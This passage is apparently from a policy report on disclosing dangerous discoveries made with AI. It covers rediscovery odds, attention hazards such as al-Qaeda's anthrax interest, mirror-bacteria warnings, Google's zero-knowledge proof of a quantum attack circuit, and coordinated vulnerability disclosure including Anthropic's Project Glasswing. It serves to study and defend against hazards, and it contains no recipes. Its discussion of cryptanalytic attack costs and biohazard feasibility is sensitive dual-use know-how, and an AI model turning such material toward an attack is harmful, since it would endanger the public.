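In 1973 very few people outside intelligence agencies could have repeated Cocks's work. AI makes *n* much larger for findings that need only a good question and a capable model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. On average, each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000.

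This is the cost of a successful search. The model claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost roughly eleven times as much, or about $1,000 to $11,000. That is cheap for a company or a government, and someone who already knows which problem has a solution can avoid most of the failures. Other findings need far more computing. OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours before they solved Navier–Stokes, and exchanged 4.9 million messages across all the problems they attempted. Few groups could afford to repeat that work.

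The other limit is access to a capable model, and that limit doesn't last long. An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot watch what people ask it or cut them off. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* puts open models about six to eight months behind the leading companies' models, without giving a source. But in June, intelligence agencies from five countries, including the United States and Britain, similarly warned that the timeline for advanced hacking abilities becoming widely available "is not years, it is months."

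If open models trail the leading ones by six months, a company that withholds a finding made by a model it has just released can expect outsiders to have a comparable model in about six months. The finding could stay secret longer, because they would still have to ask the right question. If it came from an unreleased model, the company also gains the time by which that model is ahead of its public ones. The lag may also be longer in specialised fields, because an open model that matches a leading one on general tests may be worse at tasks such as designing proteins.

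A public model can sometimes reproduce what an unreleased model found. OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician then got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The announcement had revealed that the conjecture was false, which must have made the search easier. Even so, a public model could find the answer, and apparently nobody had got it to do so before the announcement.

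### Why similar models make the same discoveries

The simple model assumes that the groups search independently, but groups using the same AI model don't. Suppose 20 groups share one AI model, and there is an even chance that it can make a certain finding. If it can, each group makes the finding at a rate of 0.2 a year, and otherwise none does. The average rate is still 0.1 a year per group, as in the earlier example, but the chance that the finding stays unknown is quite different.

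| Chance that the secret survives | Independent groups | Groups sharing one model |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 37% | 57% |
| Two years | 2% | 50% |

Correlation can therefore make a secret last longer, because the groups all miss the finding together. This gives little reassurance to a custodian whose finding came from the shared model, since it already knows that the model can produce the finding. Such a custodian has only about a 14% chance of keeping the secret for six months, and several groups may make the discovery at nearly the same time.

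Different companies' models are less alike than copies of one model, but they learn from much of the same public text and their developers use similar methods. People also give them the same famous problems. The models may therefore reach the same finding at about the same stage of development, as seems to have happened with VP ≠ VNP.

Ivezic (2026), in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used*, warns against drawing too strong a conclusion from the unclonable encryption papers. Ragavan guided the model in two-hour stretches, while the other team ran it inside software that made it criticise its own solutions, yet both arrived at essentially the same construction. A shared model would explain this, but so would a problem with only one natural solution, which groups using unrelated models would also reach.

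Ivezic worries mainly that several researchers could use the same model to check a claim and all miss the same flaw. A custodian could make a similar mistake by testing whether other groups' models can reproduce its finding and treating their failure as evidence that the secret is safe. If those models all have the same weakness, the next release could fix it and allow every group to reproduce the finding at once.

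## Can a danger be announced without giving the discovery away?

How soon rivals rediscover a withheld finding depends partly on how hard they look for it. A warning can make them look harder even if it contains no method, because they learn from it that there is something to find. Silence can do the same if people notice it. A custodian who wants to alert defenders therefore has to judge how much more attackers would learn with the warning than without it.

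### Why it helps to know that something is possible

Researchers often don't know whether a problem has a solution, so they have to decide when to give up. Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that a cipher has a practical weakness. If the weakness exists, the team would take a year on average to find it. After two years without success, the chance that it exists has fallen to

0.5e^(−2) / (0.5e^(−2) + 0.5) ≈ 12%,

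and the team would be sensible to work on something else. A rival team that has heard that the weakness exists would put the same two years down to bad luck and keep going. In this model, it would need only one more year on average.

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, adds that the hard part is often knowing to work on a problem.

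An announcement can also show people where to look. A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* recalled that in 2017, researchers announced an attack on the RSA keys made by a common type of chip but held back the details. Other cryptographers reconstructed the attack within a week.

The Soviet atomic project expanded after the United States showed that a bomb worked. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the project, says that in October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Holloway estimates that the project had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more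 than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium.

These figures can't isolate the effect of knowing that a bomb was possible, because Hiroshima also showed Stalin that a rival had one, and the end of the war freed people and money. But Soviet officials already had detailed secret reports, and the explosion removed any suspicion that they were disinformation.

### The warning that al-Qaeda noticed

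Al-Qaeda's correspondence describes a case of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. After the American invasion of Afghanistan, a journalist bought two computers in Kabul that had reportedly come from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They contained a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, dated 15 April 1999, about a book on biological and chemical weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes al-Zawahiri's remark that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He wrote that the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple the weapons were to produce.

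The article suggests that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Both events could have contributed. But Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, and he had no obvious reason to invent the source of his interest.

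Western warnings seem to have led al-Qaeda to seek biological weapons without giving it the skill to make them. Its programme had an initial budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. Al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory when American forces arrived in 2001.

Zawahiri was struck by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. The claim was wrong for a group like his, and it may have led al-Qaeda to waste its time. Still, officials could have asked for vaccines and detectors without publicly claiming that an attack would be easy.

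### What people learn from silence

In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron hitting it. American scientists did not respond to the discovery. A Soviet colleague later said this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb, according to a history blog by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books.

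During the war, Flerov tried to revive Soviet nuclear research and argued for it at a seminar in Kazan, according to a biography by the Atomic Heritage Foundation. He then noticed that new papers on nuclear physics had disappeared from American journals. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too.

Flerov's inference was sound, but it is less clear that his letter changed anything, because Soviet leaders had other evidence. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that the army recalled him from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the letter alone probably would not have made a difference. Holloway says Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 after receiving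 information about German research.

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much silence should change someone's mind. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an AI company has solved a sensitive problem. If it has, there is a 90% chance that it will say nothing. If it hasn't, there is still a 50% chance that it will say nothing, because it may have no reason to mention the problem. After hearing nothing, you should put the chance that the company has solved it at

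(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 17%.

The result depends heavily on how much the company would otherwise publish. Physicists published on fission constantly before the war. If there were only a 5% chance that they would go silent without a secret project, the same starting probability of 10% would rise to 67%. But you can learn almost nothing from the silence of a company that hardly ever discusses problems it hasn't solved.

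The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy made an inference like Flerov's on BBC Radio 4 in November 2026. Rumours about encryption were already circulating, and AI companies had been announcing solutions to other famous problems. According to the Greek news site Newsbomb, du Sautoy asked why nobody was talking about the central problem in protecting electronic secrets. He said some people suspected that the companies had already solved it and were keeping the solution secret because the consequences would be so large.

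This suspicion was reasonable, but the companies' silence was weak evidence for it, since companies rarely announce that they have failed to solve a famous problem. The same article reports Aaronson's view that the two main possibilities were that AI had found a new way to break encryption or had shown that no such method was possible. The following week, the NSA confirmed that AI companies had made some secret discoveries about encryption, but the public still doesn't know whether those discoveries concerned the problem du Sautoy had in mind.

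### Can a custodian make its silence uninformative?

Governments have tried to solve this problem by refusing to comment on a whole subject. In the 1970s, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had records about a secret ship, the Glomar Explorer, and American officials still call this a Glomar response. An AI company could similarly refuse to say whether its models had found, failed to find or even looked for weaknesses in encryption. If it refused in every case, an observer who thought there was a 10% chance that the models had found a weakness would have no reason to change that estimate.

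The company has to adopt this rule before it has anything to hide, because adopting it later would suggest that it had made a dangerous discovery. Suppose companies have a 50% chance of introducing such a rule after a dangerous discovery, but only a 5% chance otherwise. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that a company had made such a discovery should raise that estimate to about 53% after seeing it introduce the rule. The rule also stops the company from sharing harmless results and failed attacks, which CIRG's cryptographers wanted as evidence that an encryption method is sound.

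A company would give up less with a fixed delay. If it publishes every cryptography result six months after finding it, outsiders can't infer danger from its silence during those six months. But the company may still not want to publish the most dangerous results when the six months end. If it extends the delay only for those, anyone who learns that a result is overdue knows that it is dangerous.

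The company could also delay some harmless results at random. Suppose 5% of its results are dangerous, and it keeps back all of these and a tenth of the others. The chance that an overdue result is dangerous is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 34%.

This partly hides which results are dangerous, but the company would delay almost two harmless results for each dangerous one. Under either rule, results can still leak and defenders don't learn what to do. If a finding calls for public action, its custodian eventually has to disclose something about it.

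### The mirror-life warning

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* about *mirror bacteria*, which nobody had made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed.

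Chemists already make mirror versions of individual proteins and pieces of DNA. These could be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. The same property could make a whole mirror bacterium dangerous. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and they often need to cut up bacterial proteins before producing antibodies. The enzymes that do the cutting would mostly fail on mirror proteins. Viruses that kill bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria, would have similar trouble with mirror bacteria.

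Adamala and her colleagues concluded that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people and many other animals and plants, and might spread through the environment with little to stop them. Mirror bacteria could not use many of the natural nutrients that come in left- and right-handed forms, but they could live on some nutrients that don't. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to create them, but it did not ask for a ban on mirror molecules.

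The group also released a technical report of about 300 pages, which assessed the main obstacles to building a mirror cell, the likely effects on immune systems and ecosystems, and possible countermeasures. The report discussed broad routes to a mirror cell but gave no working procedure, and nobody had one. Almost all the hazard was in the idea of a mirror cell and the argument that one could be catastrophic.

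The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria went public early because they thought creating one was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. That left time for scientists and governments to agree on limits before anyone's laboratory or career depended on building one. The group also needed to reach people who might otherwise build one without knowing the risk. Adamala, one of its members, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

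*Wired* had already publicized the idea in 2010, in an article called *Mirror-Image Cells Could Transform Science — or Kill Us All*. The 2024 warning probably told a determined reader little about how to make a mirror cell, but it made the danger much more credible. A state or terrorist group could take it as a recommendation, as Zawahiri did with Western fears about anthrax. For now, anyone who tried to build mirror cells would need years of difficult research to obtain a weapon that might kill them too. But the warning will still be available when the work becomes easier, and AI may make that happen sooner.

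Some scientists thought the reaction to mirror life risked going too far. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes mirror proteins and DNA, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms remained a distant prospect and that fear of them should not halt research on mirror molecules. The disagreement is mainly about which research to restrict. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, could produce valuable drugs, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell. Nobody can safely make mirror bacteria to test how dangerous they would be, so judgments of the danger rest on theory and on experiments with their components.

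The warning started the intended discussion. Scientists discussed it in 2025 at a meeting in California marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, then at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The US policy of July 2026 on high-risk research also seems broad enough to deny federal funding for attempts to create them, since resistance to treatment is one of the outcomes it lists.

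### Google's proof of a hidden circuit

The mirror-life group could show its evidence. But in March 2026, Google wanted to warn people about an attack without revealing the attack's design, so it needed another way to convince them.

Gidney had found a way to cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography about tenfold. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met objections because some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their encryption before a quantum computer could break it. The compromise was to publish figures for the resources the attack would need and prove them without revealing the method. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google also consulted the US government.

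Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported that the attack needs at most 1,200 *logical qubits* and 90 million *Toffoli gates*. A logical qubit is a reliable unit built from hundreds of error-prone physical ones, and a Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive basic operation that largely determines how long the attack takes. Another version uses more qubits but fewer gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could run either version, though no such machine exists yet. With some of the work done in advance, it could find a Bitcoin user's private key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment in progress.

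The secret was a quantum *circuit*, a sequence of operations, for adding two points on the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. An attack repeats this step 28 times, so proving the cost of the step is enough to estimate the cost of the attack. Google proved that one of its circuits uses at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates. Looking up the points to add takes about 0.2 million more each time, according to Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The total is

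28 × (2.7 million + 0.2 million) ≈ 81 million,

which is within the 90 million that Google announced.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Google's worked as follows:

1. Google wrote a public program that simulates a circuit, checks its answers and counts its qubits and gates. Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but they can handle this type.
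2. The program generated 9,024 test inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit. Any change to the circuit would change the tests, so Google couldn't simply choose tests that its circuit would pass.
3. Google ran the program on its secret circuit, using software that also produced a short certificate that the program had run correctly and accepted the circuit.
4. Anyone could check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

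These tests don't show that the circuit is always right. If it failed on a fraction *f* of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests would be

(1 − *f*)^9024.

A circuit that fails 1% of the time would have practically no chance of passing. One that fails 0.1% of the time would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, so a dishonest company could keep making small changes until a version passed. Such cheating would hardly matter here, because the attack still works if the circuit makes occasional mistakes.

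The software was a more serious weakness. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used bugs in Google's program to forge a proof for a circuit that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates. Google's original checking software accepted the proof. Google has since fixed the bugs, and they don't affect its scientific claims. But outsiders had to trust the code as well as the mathematics, and a custodian with faulty code could unintentionally mislead everyone.

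### What the proof gave away

Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their proof leaked two facts about the method. The circuit performs ordinary reversible arithmetic on a quantum computer, and the attack groups its additions to reduce their number. Neither was surprising, since recent work had already used both techniques.

Outsiders could learn more from the published resource counts. Trail of Bits noted that one established approach to the most resource-intensive step needs about 512 extra qubits to keep the calculation reversible. Google's smaller circuit used only 1,175 qubits in total, so if Google had started from that approach, it must have found a way around this overhead. The proof therefore showed competitors which problem to solve and how good a solution was possible.

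The authors' names were also a clue. Four months earlier, Gidney and his colleagues had published a new way to save space in multiplication, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication uses more resources than any other part of the secret circuit. Gidney writes that anyone could have found the key idea by reading the team's earlier papers, and that the team did not expect the secret to last the year.

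The secrecy lasted two months. On 1 June, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, on publishing a full design based on the same main ideas, along with his code. Schrottenloher's circuits used about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He had Google's figures as a target, and nobody knows how long he would have taken without them.

Google's announcement also prompted an open competition to improve the circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July more than 100 participants and their AI agents had reduced the product of qubits and Toffoli gates to less than half of Google's figure. The comparison is inexact because the two circuits receive their inputs differently. When Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit for a complete attack, its reported resource requirements were still lower than those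 of either Google circuit. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both papers.

Gidney concluded that zero-knowledge proofs were the wrong strategy and that researchers "should just publish openly". He thinks announcing a secret can attract far more people to a small field. He also points out that the proof reveals who knows the secret, which could put those people in danger once attackers have a quantum computer to use it on.

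Aaronson had predicted in April that other groups might soon find the circuit. Google's secrecy had reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 did not publish their calculation of how much uranium a bomb would need. Cryptographers he respected rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience favoured publishing.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Google's warning was more useful than keeping the circuit secret. Companies can't plan the replacement of their encryption without knowing roughly how large a machine would break it, and Babbush and colleagues argue that people who overestimate the resources needed may wait too long. The secrecy lasted only two months, a short time compared with the years it takes to replace encryption, and attackers don't yet have a machine that can run the circuit.

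A custodian can compare how a warning would affect each side's timetable. Suppose attackers will be ready in year *A* and defenders in year *D*. If the warning brings attackers forward by *a* years and defenders by *d* years, the defenders' lead becomes

(*A* − *a*) − (*D* − *d*) = (*A* − *D*) + (*d* − *a*).

The warning increases their lead if *d* is greater than *a*. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but some features of a finding make a favourable result more likely.

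One factor is how far the discovery is from a working attack. Attackers who learned about mirror bacteria in 2024 could do very little with the knowledge, while scientists and funders could change their plans at once. The warning may even have delayed attackers, because if legitimate laboratories stop working towards a mirror cell, anyone who wants one as a weapon will have to do more of the research alone.

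Announcing a danger is also safer when few people could carry out the attack. Only a few laboratories could make serious progress on a mirror cell, and their scientists could discuss limits with one another. The MegaSyn commentary was riskier in this respect because many chemists could already run a drug-design program in reverse, even if making the resulting molecules was harder.

The strongest reason to announce a danger publicly is that the public has to help defend against it. Thousands of organisations have to replace their encryption, and a government can't do it for them in secret. This reason applied much less to Cohen's warning about anthrax, since the government could order vaccines and detectors without telling a television audience how many people a bag of spores might kill.

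A practical attack on RSA that ran on ordinary computers would have only this last feature. Organisations would need to act, but attackers could use the method immediately, and many groups with capable AI models might be able to find it. In that case, the custodian should describe the defence in detail and say almost nothing about the discovery. The NSA came close to this in December 2026, when it listed the encryption methods to remove without claiming that anyone had broken them. It could have revealed even less by citing only quantum computers, which already justified removing those methods. But organisations had heard that argument for years without hurrying, and it would have misled them about why the NSA was suddenly in a hurry.

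## Does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work outside software?

Computer security researchers routinely handle dangerous flaws through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder first tells whoever can repair the flaw, then publishes the details after an agreed delay. AI companies already do this for software flaws that their models find. A custodian could try it on a toxic molecule or a weakness in a cipher, but it depends on somebody being able to make a repair soon.

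### From report to publication

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988. The process usually goes as follows:

1. *Report.* The finder privately describes the flaw to the *vendor*, the company or volunteer group that maintains the software. The report starts a clock.
2. *Confirmation.* The vendor reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. *Repair.* The vendor writes a correction, called a *patch*.
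4. *Deadline.* The clock runs out, even if the patch isn't ready.
5. *Publication.* The finder releases the technical details, and users install the patch if they haven't already.

When Anthropic found a flaw in the Firefox browser, one researcher reproduced it on the latest version and two colleagues confirmed it. They then sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, a description and a patch written by Claude. While they did this, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

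CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline for publishing a flaw at 45 days after the first report. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then wait another 30 days after the patch came out before disclosing it. In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The main exceptions are flaws that attackers are already using or that someone else has already published. Hardware flaws may occasionally get a longer deadline.

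Project Zero also gives a limited early warning. In July 2025 it began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product the flaw affects and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). Unlike a warning about a famous cipher, this reveals very little, because all complex software has flaws.

### Why set a deadline?

For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when flaws were made public. Google Project Zero (2019) says that many repairs took more than six months and some were never made. A vendor has little reason to hurry over a flaw that nobody else seems to know about, but attackers may have found it too. CERT/CC says that researchers who see no progress often publish on their own to force a repair.

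Of 1,927 flaws that Google's Project Zero handled between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 85% within the 90-day deadline and another 12% during a two-week extension. Google published the other 60, or 3%, without a patch. These figures don't show what vendors would have done without a deadline. But Ashish Arora and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that once a flaw was public, a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

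Publishing a flaw also attracts attackers. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records from 11 million Windows computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. These attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before the flaws were disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Google has argued that missing a deadline does little short-term harm, because an attacker usually needs several flaws and must work hard to turn a report into an attack. AI has weakened this argument, and Project Zero now assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as a patch reveals it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, vendors told the team that switching immediately to shorter deadlines would expose unrepaired flaws and might make some vendors give up.

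Suppose a deadline makes every repair *s* days faster. Vendors miss it for a fraction *f* of flaws, which then stay public and unrepaired for *u* days. If a flaw causes harm at a daily rate *k* while it is secret and *h* once it is public, the deadline reduces total harm when

*s* × *k* > *f* × *u* × (*h* − *k*).

If *s* and *u* are equal and vendors miss 3% of deadlines, the deadline is worthwhile as long as publishing a flaw makes it less than about 33 times as harmful. If vendors miss 60%, the limit falls to about 2.7 times. A deadline therefore works well only if vendors usually meet it.

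### When a government keeps the flaw

The US government sometimes finds flaws that its intelligence agencies would like to use. It decides whether to tell the vendor by following the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, and officials from several departments try to agree on what to do, voting if they can't.

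The charter gives them four groups of considerations:

- *Defence*: how many people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a patch.
- *Intelligence, policing and military operations*: how useful the flaw is, and whether other methods would do the same job.
- *Business*: how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
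- *International relations*: how other countries would react.

Officials reconsider a flaw they keep every year.

The best-known failure is EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the attack. Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch in May, when the WannaCry malware used EternalBlue to disrupt hospitals in Britain and computers around the world.

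Critics also object that the NSA runs the secretariat while benefiting from the flaws, and that officials can leave some flaws out of the process because of agreements with the companies that supplied them. Outsiders can't tell how often the government keeps a flaw secret. An intelligence report that became public in 2025 lists the number of flaws the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023, which was 39, but not the number it kept.

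The case for keeping flaws secret depends on attackers being unlikely to find them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of more than 200 flaws and estimated that other people discover and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws each year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, put yearly rediscovery at 15 to 20%. Both estimates predate capable AI. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports of flaws as in 2023. The total number of reports has probably grown too, so the chance of rediscovery may have risen by less. Even so, an annual review is slow when finders are moving to 30-day deadlines.

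The process covers weaknesses in information systems, so it offers little guidance on pathogens or poisons. The United States has also renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so it has no lawful weapon to protect by keeping such a finding secret, though it may have defensive reasons to do so. A weakness in encryption is different because the NSA could use it to read foreign messages.

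### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the largest test so far of coordinated disclosure with AI. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their own products before attackers had similar tools. It invited about 150 more organisations in June. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, but that figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners.

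There is better evidence on the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Six firms try to reproduce each flaw they check, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they checked. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without this check, often because maintainers had asked to see everything.

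By November, maintainers had repaired 629 of the reported flaws, or 12%, up from 97 of 1,596, or 6%, in May, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Many of the later reports were still recent, but the May reports were all more than 90 days old. Even if all 629 repairs had come from the May group, they would cover only 39% of it. Some of the May reports were mistaken or duplicates, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. Still, the repair rate is far below the 85% that Project Zero's vendors achieved in 90 days.

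The most likely explanation is that maintainers had too much to do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that some maintainers asked the company to slow down. A deadline can push a company to hire more engineers, but it does little to speed up a volunteer who already works every evening.

Independent analysts have been more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's own total rose by 208 over roughly the same period, so the ledger probably lags behind the actual repairs. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers had also repaired 18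 flaws before Anthropic told them, so keeping a finding secret doesn't always prevent others from discovering it before disclosure.

The 94.2% also includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck links these reports to a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so Stenberg's results don't directly contradict the firms' 94.2%.

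Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a 90-day deadline, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. From 1 January 2027, it will publish high and critical flaws after 30 days and others after 45, according to Punto Informatico's *Dettagli sulle vulnerabilità dopo 30 giorni per colpa dell'AI*. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, Anthropic explained that it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months.

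In June, VulnCheck found that ten flaws were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. The policy allows exceptions, and waiting may have protected users. But if a company often lets deadlines pass, vendors have less reason to take them seriously.

### Proving possession with a hash

Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the public had to take Anthropic's claims on trust. The company's ledger partly addresses this complaint by using a *cryptographic hash*, a calculation that turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string.

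According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company writes down the details of a flaw and at first publishes only a hash of that document. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the company hasn't changed it. Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, so it can't publish hashes of thousands of guesses and quietly delete the wrong ones.

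A hash proves less than Google's zero-knowledge proof of its quantum circuit, because it doesn't show that the finding is correct. A hash also proves possession only from the day outsiders could first see it. Anthropic's "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than that day.

Short findings need an extra precaution. If Ekins had published a hash of each toxic molecule on his list, someone could have repeated the MegaSyn run, hashed the 40,000 results and looked for matches. He could have prevented this by adding a long random number *r* to each finding *m* before calculating the hash:

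hash(*r*, *m*).

He would keep *r* secret until he published the molecule. A custodian could use the same method to prove later that it had found a hazard by a certain date, without revealing the hazard.

### Three hazards

Coordinated disclosure fits some findings much better than others.

| | Software flaw | Weak cipher | New biological hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The vendor | Standards bodies, large technology companies and governments | Health agencies and developers of vaccines or drugs |
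| What counts as a fix | A patch that users have installed | A replacement in the most important systems | A treatment, vaccine or other protection that people can get |
| Does the fix reveal the danger? | Usually, and quickly | Not if a replacement was already planned | Sometimes |
| What should end the delay | A fixed deadline | Progress on replacement, with a latest date | A defence, or a review that finds secrecy no longer helps |

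For a software flaw, the usual deadline makes sense if the vendor has enough people to meet it. The custodian can make the deadline easier to meet by sending a tested patch with the report and by not sending hundreds of reports at once.

No single vendor could protect users from a practical attack on RSA. Publishing the attack after 90 days would expose almost everyone, since organisations have until the 2030s to finish replacing their encryption. Project Zero set a smaller precedent when it extended its deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. CERT/CC's exception to its disclosure deadline for flaws that require changes to standards would also apply.

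But the custodian can't count on several years of secrecy. If a finding stays unknown for two years on average, it has only about a 14% chance of staying unknown for four years under the simple model of rediscovery. The custodian should therefore tie publication to the replacement of the most important systems, and have a plan for publishing defensive advice immediately if someone else finds the attack.

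A biological hazard may have no vendor. A developer can repair a gap in DNA-screening software, but nobody can patch the human immune system. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Developers could test that vaccine in people at risk of catching the disease. They can't run an ordinary trial against a pathogen that exists only as an oracle's prediction, so they might not know whether their defence works.

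### Adapting the routine to biology and chemistry

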